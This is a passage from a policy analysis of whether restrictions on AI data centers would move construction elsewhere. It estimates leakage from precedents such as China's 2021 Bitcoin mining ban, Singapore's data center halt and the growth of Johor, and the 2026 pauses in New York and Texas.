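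Near the affected American plants, the amount of lead in the air fell by 44% compared with places that already met the new limit. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. The value added of Mexican battery recyclers rose by 243% from 2008 to 2013, after rising by 62% in the previous five years. In other Mexican metal industries, it fell by 2% on average over the same period. Within two miles of the Mexican plants, the share of babies born underweight rose by 2 percentage points relative to neighborhoods slightly farther away.

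Even in this case, most of the industry stayed. American output of recycled lead fell by only 13% between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of the 15 plants were still operating at the end of that period. Tanaka and colleagues do not estimate a leakage rate, but they show how quickly trade can respond when a rule is expensive to meet and the work is easy to move, as it is here because batteries and lead are both fairly easy to transport. They think this combination may be unusual, since industries with high cleanup costs tend to be hard to relocate.

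### Would data centers stay put for the same reasons?

European factories had little reason to leave because permits were cheap for most of the period. The price passed €30 in the first trading phase, but permits from that phase were almost worthless by the end of 2007. After another peak in 2008, the price fell to between €8 and €15. For a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a price of €15 adds €6 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Few data centers would move abroad over such a charge, because chips account for so much of their cost. The European results are a reasonable guide to what would happen if a government made data centers pay somewhat more for electricity, but not if it imposed a freeze, which no developer can pay to avoid. Low prices may not fully explain the European results, however, since investment moved in the Chinese pilots at $5 per tonne.

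The EU also gave manufacturers most of their permits for free in those years. Colmer and colleagues argue that this should not change how much a firm emits, because it can sell any permit it doesn't use. But free permits spare the firm most of what it would otherwise pay, and if a plant has to stay open to keep receiving them, they give the firm a reason not to leave. A freeze has nothing comparable to free permits.

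French manufacturers could also comply by buying better equipment, as could an operator under an energy cap. But a developer whose project is frozen can only wait, abandon it or build in another country.

Transport costs protect some heavy industries, but they hardly protect data centers. Cement is heavy and cheap, so shipping it far can easily cost more than a modest carbon price. Electricity is a closer comparison because, like data, it travels by wire, and American states that cap power plant emissions can import it from neighbors that don't. Chen and colleagues cite a modeled leakage rate of 45% for California's system, well above the average for emissions trading. Measurements of actual trade between states are less conclusive. They show a small but statistically significant rise in coal generation outside the regulated states, and a larger rise from other fuels that could be due to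 chance.

The studies of European firms and trade mostly describe existing factories, which are expensive to abandon. Existing data centers are also expensive to abandon, but a freeze stops new ones. The evidence on new investment is therefore the most relevant to a freeze, and researchers have found the clearest leakage there.

The battery case also fits the expectation that a short freeze would leak less than a long one. Mexico had at least 11 battery-recycling plants before the American rule changed, yet exports to them took six years to quadruple. But even during a short freeze, developers could commit to foreign sites and keep them after it ended.

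## What happened when China banned cryptocurrency mining?

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison for AI than cement or car batteries, because it also uses buildings full of specialized chips that run computations on electricity. China mined more cryptocurrency than any other country until 2021, when the government banned mining, partly to save energy. Economists have since estimated how much of the electricity use reappeared in the United States.

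### Why miners move

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, relies on miners rather than a bank or company to keep its records. Miners compete to add each new batch of transactions by running machines that guess numbers until one fits, and the winner receives newly created bitcoins and transaction fees. In May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were competing and drew about 13 GW (de Vries et al., 2022, *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*). Electricity makes up around half of a miner's costs, and mining needs little else besides an internet connection, so miners go where power is cheap. Many Chinese miners used to move twice a year, to Sichuan for its hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-burning provinces such as Xinjiang in the dry season.

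Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. The total reward in bitcoins therefore stays the same when miners leave, and those who remain get a larger share. After world mining power fell by 38% in June 2021 and the difficulty adjusted, a machine that kept running earned about 1.6 times as many bitcoins as before (1 ÷ 0.62). Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, argue that such profits attract new miners elsewhere until mining returns to its old level, unless the ban permanently changes the price of bitcoin.

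That would be 100% leakage, but it requires that miners abroad can expand without limit at the old cost. When the total reward is fixed, the pay per unit of computing falls in inverse proportion to total computing, which corresponds to a price elasticity of demand (η) of 1 in the leakage formula. If foreign sites and power are harder to get than Chinese ones were, mining settles at a lower level and leakage stays below 100%.

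### The ban and the shift in national shares

Inner Mongolia moved first, proposing rules against new mining projects in February 2021. On 21 May a committee of China's central government promised a nationwide crackdown. Within a month, the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining had issued strict orders against it, and Sichuan had told electricity companies to cut miners off immediately. The crackdown was meant to limit financial risk as well as save energy. Vice Premier Liu He warned that cryptocurrencies threatened China's financial markets, as Fortune (2021) reported.

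The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center, estimates where mining takes place from the internet addresses of machines that connect to several large groups of miners. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, published its figures for the period before the ban, and Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, added the first months after it:

| Share of world Bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 |
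|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11% |

China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so some of the later growth abroad would have happened anyway. Part of the jump in the American share also came from the fall in the world total. Even if no other country had added any machines, the loss of China's 46% would have raised the American share from 16.8% to 31%.

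Total world mining power is better evidence of relocation. It fell 38% in June, then rose 20% over July and August, and by early October Rauchs expected it to recover fully soon. By March 2023 Bitcoin mining was drawing 15.4 GW, according to Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023), which was more than before the ban. But a full recovery does not prove full leakage, since mining might have grown more if China had allowed it.

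Some Chinese miners also started again within months, despite the ban. In more recent estimates, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* puts China's share of world mining at about 14% at the end of 2025, and Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* puts it at 12% in 2026.

### How much electricity use moved to the United States

*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) estimates the ban's effect by comparing electricity use in regions with and without much mining. It uses monthly data for 31 Chinese provinces and 48 American states from January 2018 to July 2023. The estimated effect in China is any drop in the mining provinces' electricity use relative to the rest of the country after May 2021, provided the two had moved in parallel before then. The paper also looks for a relative rise in the five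 main American mining states: Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California. The comparison adjusts for weather, seasons and each region's own trend.

When they analyzed the two countries together, they found that monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of the five American states:

fall in China = 4 × 1,692 = 6,768 GWh a month

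rise in the United States = 5 × 419 = 2,095 GWh a month

leakage rate = 2,095 ÷ 6,768 = 31%

This figure is probably too low, because 1,692 GWh overstates the fall in China. In the equation George and colleagues used, 1,692 GWh is the difference between the effect in a Chinese mining province and the effect in an American mining state. The American effect was a rise of 419 GWh, so the Chinese effect was a fall of 1,692 − 419 = 1,273 GWh. They also analyzed China by itself and found a similar fall of 1,170 GWh per province.

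California is another problem. It accounts for over a third of the American increase, yet George and colleagues found no press reports of large mining sites there, and some of its apparent mining may be internet traffic passing through. Without California, the rise is 313 GWh in each of four states. The leakage rate depends heavily on these choices:

| Calculation | Fall in China (GWh a month) | Rise in the US (GWh a month) | Leakage |
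|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Joint analysis, with the Chinese fall corrected | 5,092 | 2,095 | 41% |
| Each country analyzed separately | 4,680 | 2,080 | 44% |
| Separately, without California | 4,680 | 1,252 | 27% |

Even these numbers are imprecise. The margin of error for China alone runs from a fall of about 2,500 GWh per province to a slight rise. Sichuan showed no fall, perhaps because miners there switched to small dams that escaped regulators' notice. Anything else that sped up growth in electricity use in the American mining states after May 2021, such as new data centers or a high bitcoin price, would also count as leakage in this comparison.

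Trade records make it more likely that Chinese mining moved abroad. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products, mainly because of sales to the United States. Within the United States, the equipment went mostly to states that already had large mining sites. Electricity use there rose in business and industry but not in households.

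### Old coal plants ran more

Leakage was higher for electricity from fossil fuels. George and colleagues found that monthly fossil generation fell by 1,421 GWh in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 426 GWh in each of the five American mining states. Leakage was therefore (5 × 426) ÷ (4 × 1,421), or 37%. Applying the same correction to the Chinese figure as before raises this to 54%.

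Daily records from 1,250 American power plants show that the extra electricity came from older coal plants. After the ban, an older coal plant in a mining state generated about 42 GWh a month more than one in a state without much mining, or about 10% of its earlier output, and ran almost two hours longer per day. Newer coal plants and gas plants showed no clear change. Older coal plants elsewhere in the country were winding down, so the miners' arrival seems to have kept some of those in mining states in business.

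In China, fossil generation fell even in Yunnan, which gets over 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. When miners stop using hydropower, it can replace coal power that other customers were using, including in other provinces. Two very large dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan a month after the ban, which makes its effect harder to isolate there. But the result held when George and colleagues accounted for the new dams, and fossil generation also fell in Inner Mongolia, where hydropower capacity hardly changed.

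### Other destinations

The global leakage rate must have been higher if mining also moved to countries other than the United States. George and colleagues had no monthly electricity data for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran. They found little change in mining power outside the United States, but evidence from Kazakhstan suggests many machines went there.

*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) draws on interviews with people in the industry during three months in the country. Trucks full of mining machines crossed the border from China. A manager at one of the largest mining companies got dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners who wanted somewhere to plug in their machines. Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, after years of 1% to 2% growth, and power demand was 1.5 GW higher than the year before. If 1 GW of that increase came from mining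 that had left China, that mining used about 730 GWh a month. This would add about 16 percentage points to the leakage rate, measured against a fall of 4,680 GWh in China.

But Kazakhstan didn't keep all of this mining for long, because a country with little spare power can host a displaced industry only until its own residents run short of electricity. In January 2022 a blackout left the south of the country without power for about twelve hours, and the government then told most miners to stop. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mining sites. Some of the machines at those sites may have moved again, perhaps to countries with more reliable grids, and some may never have found another site.

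The other limit is that the electricity data end a little over two years after the ban. Foreign miners could continue to expand after that, which would increase leakage. Mining was also returning to China, which reduces the ban's own effect.

### Why other studies reach different conclusions

De Vries and colleagues estimated that the ban made Bitcoin mining dirtier. They multiplied each country's share of mining by the average carbon intensity of its electricity, with separate figures for American states. Mining emitted an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, a rise of 17%. The renewable share of mining's electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%, as miners lost access to Chinese hydropower and some of them moved to Kazakhstan, which has many inefficient coal plants.

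This is consistent with the finding that the ban reduced fossil generation overall, because De Vries and colleagues measured emissions per unit of electricity, while George and colleagues measured changes in electricity use and generation. If each unit of electricity emits 17% more carbon, mining's total emissions still fall if it uses at least 15% less electricity than it would have without the ban.

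Ibañez and colleagues modeled possible future bans, assuming that all the banned mining moves to other countries in proportion to the mining those countries already have. This assumption sets leakage in computing at 100%, so the effect on emissions depends only on the difference in carbon intensity between countries. In their model, a ban in Canada raises world emissions by 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while one in Kazakhstan lowers them by 3.4 million. A fully enforced ban on the mining that remains in China would lower them by 2.1 million.

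The studies disagree about hydropower. The model predicts that a ban in Yunnan would raise world emissions, because it assumes miners there use the province's mostly clean electricity. George and colleagues found that fossil generation in Yunnan fell by about 900 GWh a month. Their method suits this question better because it measures the change in fossil generation directly instead of relying on a provincial average. De Vries and colleagues also used averages, which they acknowledge can understate emissions where mining brings old fossil plants back into use.

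The assumption that all mining relocates after a ban is best treated as an upper limit. It may be nearly right over many years if cheap power is plentiful abroad. But in the first two years after China's ban, the measured move to the United States was well short of full relocation, and other countries probably made up only part of the difference.

### When Ethereum stopped mining

A restriction can also lose some of its effect without anything crossing a border. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, gave up mining on 15 September 2022. It now chooses who adds the next batch of transactions by a lottery among people who deposit some of their currency, which uses over 99% less electricity. Ethereum's miners were left with large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), versatile chips of the kind most AI also runs on.

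Many Ethereum miners switched to other cryptocurrencies when Ethereum stopped using mining. George and colleagues found that computing on five other cryptocurrencies jumped by a combined 245 trillion guesses per second right afterward. Ethereum had lost about 830 trillion, so the jump offset about 30% of the saving.

They call this a rough approximation, since a guess takes more work in some currencies than in others. The figure may also be too high, because two of the five currencies, Litecoin and Dogecoin, account for 60 trillion of the increase, and miners use specialized machines for them, not GPUs. The cleanest comparison is with Ethereum Classic, whose puzzle is nearly the same as Ethereum's was. Ethereum Classic gained 140 trillion, which is 17% of what Ethereum lost.

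None of these currencies replaced Ethereum as a major user of electricity either. By April 2024 Dogecoin was the second-largest emitter, with one thirty-seventh of Bitcoin's emissions, according to CCRI (2024), a company that estimates the carbon footprint of cryptocurrencies. The smaller currencies also pay fixed rewards, which were never large enough to support all of Ethereum's former miners.

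George and colleagues also estimated that American electricity use fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW at the moment of the switch, which is hard to believe. Bitcoin mining drew about 13 GW worldwide in 2021, and de Vries and colleagues put that at roughly two thirds of the electricity used by all cryptocurrencies. That leaves about 6.5 GW worldwide for all the others, less than the low end of the estimated American drop. Americans also start to turn off their air conditioning in mid-September, and the study's weather controls may not have removed all of that effect.

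### How far AI resembles mining

Mining sites are much easier to move than AI data centers. Many are rows of shipping containers next to a power supply. Frances, in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites estimates from the investment firm CoinShares that a mining site costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $15 million for an AI data center. Miners can also switch off when power runs short, while AI customers expect nearly continuous service. Fewer places could take in displaced AI at short notice, so leakage should build up more slowly than it did with mining.

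China ordered running mining machines to stop, so their owners had to sell them, ship them abroad or leave them idle. The closest AI equivalent would be an order to shut down data centers. A construction freeze would instead redirect chips that haven't been installed yet, which are at least as easy to send abroad as used mining machines.

Cloud companies can also move AI work abroad without moving any machines. Miners never needed to do this, because they have no customers to serve and Bitcoin pays the same reward wherever the winning machine is.

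Bitcoin machines are useless for almost anything but mining, so a Chinese owner who obeyed the ban had a strong reason to export them. AI chips can also render video or analyze data. If a country restricted only AI, some owners would keep their chips at home and use them for other work, as Ethereum's miners did. That would reduce leakage abroad, but the country would also save less electricity. A law that covers large data centers regardless of use, as the American moratorium bill partly does, would prevent most of this reuse.

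Mining sites can be put to other uses. According to CoinShares, publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, because AI earns more from the same scarce electricity. The United States took in Chinese miners in 2021, and some American mining sites now host AI. A country that attracts a restricted industry can therefore gain power connections and buildings that remain valuable after the original business declines.

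An AI restriction would probably be easier to enforce than a mining ban. Estecahandy describes a three-bedroom apartment in Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, with two bedrooms full of mining machines. Small operations like that can survive a ban for years. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts can't be hidden from the grid operator, so less of the restricted activity should resume within the country.

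Demand may matter most in the long run. For mining, η is 1, while the OpenRouter evidence suggested a value below 1 for AI. Suppose AI developers abroad responded to higher prices as strongly as foreign miners did, and the restricting country had the same share of the industry as China had of mining. An η of 0.5 would then raise leakage from 31% to 47%, or from 44% to 61%. If η were 2, leakage would fall from 31% to 18%, or from 44% to 28%.

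## Where did data centers go when a place restricted them?

Places that have restricted data centers are a better guide to an AI freeze than China's Bitcoin mining ban, because miners could truck their machines elsewhere and data centers can't be moved that way. The evidence from these places is patchier, though. Singapore stopped allowing new data centers in 2019, and a large industry has since grown up next door in Malaysia. New York and Texas introduced their pauses only in the second half of 2026, so most claims about where their projects will go are still predictions.

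### Singapore's halt

Singapore was Southeast Asia's main data center hub before its government halted new construction. *Interim Report* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023), which draws on 31 interviews with people in the industry, counts 93 data centers there in 2021, totaling more than 1,000 MW. They used about 7% of the country's electricity. Singapore is also short of land and water, and its outside air is too hot to cool servers. The government cited energy use and carbon emissions as reasons for the halt.

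Singapore lifted the halt in 2022 but still restricts new data centers. For every unit of electricity that goes to the computers, a new data center may use at most 0.3 units for cooling and other overheads, and its developer has to show a clear path to 100% renewable energy. The government also rations new capacity through bidding. It awarded about 80 MW in the first round in 2023. In 2026 it provisionally awarded another 200 MW, far less than the bidders wanted, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). For comparison, the AI data centers that the IEA tracks by satellite average roughly 200 MW each.

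During the halt, companies began to build in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the halt at $35 billion, with investment from Amazon, Microsoft, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba. Chow and colleagues found that customers with sensitive data, or with work that needs very fast responses, mostly stayed in Singapore and paid more. Their interviewees expected streaming, social media and cryptocurrency mining to leave and AI to stay, but AI demand is now a large part of why companies invest in Johor.

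Estimates of Johor's data center capacity vary widely by source, and many of the largest include data centers that don't exist yet. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, put the capacity at over 1,500 MW in February 2024, but that total included sites at an early stage of planning. In the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that Business Today reports. About a quarter of that total was running. Another property firm, JLL, expects Johor to reach 7,000 MW, about eight times its current level.

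### How much of Johor's growth would have come anyway?

Singapore could never have hosted most of the data centers that developers now plan in Johor. If 1,000 MW of data centers used about 7% of Singapore's electricity, 7,000 MW would have used around half. Most of the planned capacity must therefore have causes other than Singapore's halt on new data centers. The obvious one is the worldwide AI boom, which took off only after the halt ended.

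The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments* quotes a Macquarie Capital analyst as saying that the market near Bangkok is growing faster than Johor's, from a smaller base, and that activity is picking up in Vietnam and the Philippines. These places are too far from Singapore to be natural overflow sites. Johor also has cheaper land and power than Singapore, which would have attracted some developers even without the halt.

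But Johor's location mattered. The Malay Mail reports that more than half of the data center capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam is in Malaysia. The growth would probably be less concentrated if cheap land and power were the whole explanation. Chow and colleagues' interviewees were also seeing projects shift to neighboring countries by 2023, when the AI boom had barely begun.

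Nobody knows how much Singapore would have built without the restriction, or how much less Johor would have built, so the leakage rate can't be calculated. Suppose the halt and the later rationing kept Singapore from building 600 MW. Leakage would be 50% if they caused 300 MW of Johor's 1,110 MW to be built, and 150% if they caused 900 MW.

The rate can exceed 100% here because a restriction can help a new hub get started. Chow and colleagues describe how Singapore's own hub grew, with cables, skilled workers and existing operators attracting more operators, who justified more cables. If the halt pushed the first large companies into Johor, some later ones came because the first were there. This would also explain why lifting the halt didn't bring the industry back, although Singapore's rationing is a simpler explanation.

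Business Today reports that the credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in 2026 to go to Johor. This is plausible, since only 0.7% of the rentable space there is vacant, but it is a forecast.

### Malaysia keeps the AI and turns away the rest

In February 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that for almost two years the government had been refusing new data centers unrelated to AI because of the power and water they use. It was turning away those that came only for cheap water and energy. Water Technology's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits* reports that he said applications that bring advanced technology and AI are still "easily approved".

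Johor has added its own limits. In November 2025 it stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers, which have the simplest infrastructure and often use older cooling systems that need more water. CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* reports that, according to state officials, one such site can use up to 50 million liters of water a day, about 200 times as much as a higher-tier site. A year later, the state had approved only 21 million of the 73 million liters of treated water a day that data center developers had originally applied for (Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026)), less than half of what a single lower-tier site could use.

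The water limits affect AI less than they might seem to, because operators can cool data centers without drinking water. ZDATA, a Chinese company with a 300 MW complex in Johor, says it uses only treated wastewater, and the Japanese company NTT is installing a closed cooling circuit.

Residents near the ZDATA site protested in February 2026, the first protest of its kind in Malaysia. They complained about dust, the loss of green hills behind their houses and low water pressure, which ZDATA says it didn't cause. The head of the residents' committee told CNA that he still supports the data center boom for the jobs it may bring, but wants compensation and better construction management. In Selangor, the country's richest state, the government vets projects for energy and water efficiency and wants 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems.

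Malaysia's federal freeze on ordinary data centers looks more like a country choosing the most valuable use of scarce electricity than like Singapore's restriction spreading. Such a freeze would work against a neighboring government that restricts AI to save energy, because every ordinary data center Malaysia refuses leaves more power for AI. The water rules and the protests are better evidence of spreading, since they arose from the same strain on resources that led Singapore to act, and they raise the cost of building in Johor. So far they have changed how companies build more than how much they build.

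Johor also rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, but The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck* attributes the rejections and delays to mismatched utility schedules, confusion over who is responsible for substations, and planning problems that emerged late. This is closer to a shortage of grid connections than to a policy against data centers. Some of the unmet demand may now move again. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters (in a story carried by Khaleej Times) that more developers were asking about Thailand, but that Johor remained one of the most stable places to build.

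### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland and the Netherlands restricted data centers several years before Malaysia did. Ireland's national grid operator effectively stopped offering new data center connections around Dublin, and said it didn't expect this to change before 2028. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set rules that let developers connect again, but they must provide generation or storage on or near the site that matches their demand. Since 2022 the Netherlands has kept data centers above 70 MW and 10 hectares out of most of the country, apart from designated areas in the north. Much of its grid is also full, so even ordinary businesses can wait years for a connection.

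There seems to be no good measurement of how many projects Ireland or the Netherlands lost to other countries. Measuring this would be hard because the rules and the shortage of grid capacity arrived together, so a developer who gave up on Dublin or Amsterdam might have done so without any rule. The new Irish policy may also send fewer developers abroad than a refusal would, because it lets them stay if they can pay for their own power.

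### New York's moratorium

New York became the first American state to impose a statewide moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The order exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it ends only when the state completes an environmental review, for which the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

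Critics of New York's data center moratorium immediately predicted that projects would leave the state, but none of those cited here identifies a project that has moved. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes the head of a climate risk company who expects data centers to "just move to the states with more favorable regulations". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that investment could go overseas. In *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, the R Street Institute expects some companies to leave the state and repeats a senator's statement that "China wins".

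Even if the predictions are right, it may be hard to tell from the totals. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures from Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects:

| State | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 205 | 9,797 |
| Virginia | 17,378 | 36,406 |
| Texas | 7,036 | 98,633 |

If every project planned in New York moved to Texas, the Texas pipeline would grow by only 10%. New York has such a small share of the industry that it should expect a high leakage rate.

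A project's cancellation is weak evidence that a restriction caused it. In Maine, the legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, and the governor vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a $550 million project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reports that the company that was going to run the data center pulled out anyway in June. Had the moratorium become law, people would surely have blamed it for the withdrawal. The political fight may have put the company off, but the company gave no public reason.

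### The two Texas pauses

Texas matters far more to the industry, and it changed course quickly. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection, and no project could go ahead until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The same day, ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, stopped letting data centers of 75 MW or more switch on.

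This first pause didn't apply to data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, to those that generate all their own power, or to those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026)). On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data centers until the audit was finished (Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026)). Because gas plants need air permits, this second pause also covered projects that generate their own power.

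It lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but by the end of the month there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended the grid pause, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost re-election, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium after she takes office on 19 January, which would last until the legislature passes protections for residents.

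### Did any projects move?

There is still no well-documented case of a project leaving New York or Texas because of these pauses, which isn't surprising after a few months. Some developers may also be waiting, which is often the cheapest response to a short pause. The first data center permit Texas issued after its pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, the company's launch site (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). But SpaceX has unusually strong reasons to build there.

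*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), a forecast by the energy research company Rystad Energy, also predicts that restrictions would mostly delay projects. Rystad expects American developers to add 121 GW in 2027–2030. A new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would hold back about 3 GW of this, and one lasting a year longer would hold back over 10 GW, most of which would be running by the end of 2030 anyway. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects developers to build still needs approval. Ordinary construction problems delay much more. But Rystad assumes that developers eventually build every delayed project, so its forecast can't show how many would give up or go elsewhere.

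*AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes a more pessimistic forecast from Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research. Johnson thinks Hinojosa's win puts about 13 GW in Texas at risk. He expects projects with power and permits to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. Those with neither will "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". He doesn't say how many would end up in each, so we can't calculate a leakage rate from his forecast.

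Some of the movement within the United States began before the pauses. In April 2026, Computer Weekly's *Go West! US datacentres head for available and cheap energy* reported that developers were shifting their plans toward Texas and the Midwest, mainly because power was available there. A company that drops a New York site in 2027 and builds in Indiana may be following a trend that the moratorium did little to cause.

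Private power raises the same problem. About half of the data center capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own electricity, and the August exemption gave developers another reason to choose this. After the first pause, a law firm in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) advised clients in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's connection process. But in May, Texas already had four times as many data center projects with on-site generation as any other state, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth*. Days after the September order, the environmental agency issued preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centers, Kern reports. Air permits usually take longer than two months, so the developers had almost certainly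 applied before either pause.

Waiting lists for grid connections don't settle where data centers went either, because many developers apply for several sites and build on one. ERCOT's list stood at more than 474 GW in August, over five times the grid's record demand, but by September it had put only 66.4 GW in its top category. Texas now requires developers to disclose duplicate requests within the state for this reason. In On Energy's newsletter *Election Aftershocks* (2026), an analyst at the data company Enverus predicts that restrictions will lengthen the lists, as developers who fear refusal apply in more places. A surge of applications in Oklahoma after a Texas freeze might therefore consist largely of backup plans.

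*On Energy* also explains why timing matters to developers. Before construction, they have spent less than $1 million per megawatt, so they can drop a site fairly cheaply. Once the chips have arrived, a year without power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt. A pause that spares half-finished projects, as the Texas pauses largely did, avoids most of that cost. A freeze that also stopped work in progress, like the one in the federal moratorium bill, would put far more pressure on owners to find power for their chips elsewhere.

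### Restrictions can spread too

It is getting harder for a developer who leaves one state to find another that will take the project. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures fell well short of a ban. A common type capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW, and some pauses lasted only 180 days. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026), and Rystad estimates that local bans there could block about 1 GW.

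The elections for governor matter more. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose current or incoming governor has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity. If all nine acted, projects blocked in one state would have fewer places to go, so leakage within the country would fall. But most of these candidates said they would pause construction only until new rules are ready, and some need approval from a legislature controlled by the other party.

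Texas was the favorite destination for projects from elsewhere, but its voters turned against them within about a year. Much the same happened more slowly in Johor. In both places the industry's arrival created pressure for limits, so it would be wrong to conclude that American states are in a race to the bottom. This pressure also supports Drezner's argument that governments don't listen only to investors.

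### Neighbors are not rivals

Leakage between neighbors probably overstates how many projects would go to a rival power. Singapore and Johor share a special economic zone and are close enough that many customers do not notice the difference in response time, so moving between them is about as easy as moving abroad gets. American states have even more in common. A company that moves from New York to Ohio keeps its customers, suppliers and access to chips, and remains under the same federal law. Moving from the United States to China would change all of these.

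A national freeze would also prevent developers from moving projects to another state, as they could if only New York restricted building. They would have to go abroad or wait. Some projects that would have moved to Ohio might go to Canada or the Gulf instead, and others might not be built. The leakage formula also predicts a lower rate for a national freeze, because the United States has a far larger share of world capacity than New York does.

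When a project does move, it can be unclear which country has gained. Johor hosts both American and Chinese companies, so Singapore's halt helped create a place where both can expand. A restriction in one country could similarly give a rival's companies new capacity in a third country, even if no data centers were built in the rival country itself.

Studies of relocation also can't measure how far a country falls behind just because a rival keeps building. The rival's people may not turn against data centers as Texans did, and its government may not give in if they do.

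## Could China or other countries take America's place?

Politicians of both American parties warn that China would take the lead in AI if the United States stopped building data centers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", in Latin Times' *Democratic Sen. Takes Aim At Bill To Pause Building Of Data Centers* (2026). Bennett's *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the state's pause "backwards". The economist Vance Ginn argues in the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026) that if America makes data centers harder to build, China will build them instead.

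The economist Daniel Lacalle makes the most detailed case in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026). He accepts that the United States is far ahead in AI compute, but argues that "the stock of capacity matters less than the rate of addition". China, he says, has plenty of electricity, builds quickly and gives computing the same priority as defense. In his view, China is short of advanced chips, while America is limited by electricity and politics, so a moratorium would tighten America's bottleneck without changing China's. Other countries that couldn't get American computing would then buy it from China.

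If the United States adds no AI capacity, any growth in China narrows the gap. How fast China could grow is harder to estimate and depends on which input it runs out of first.

### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up.

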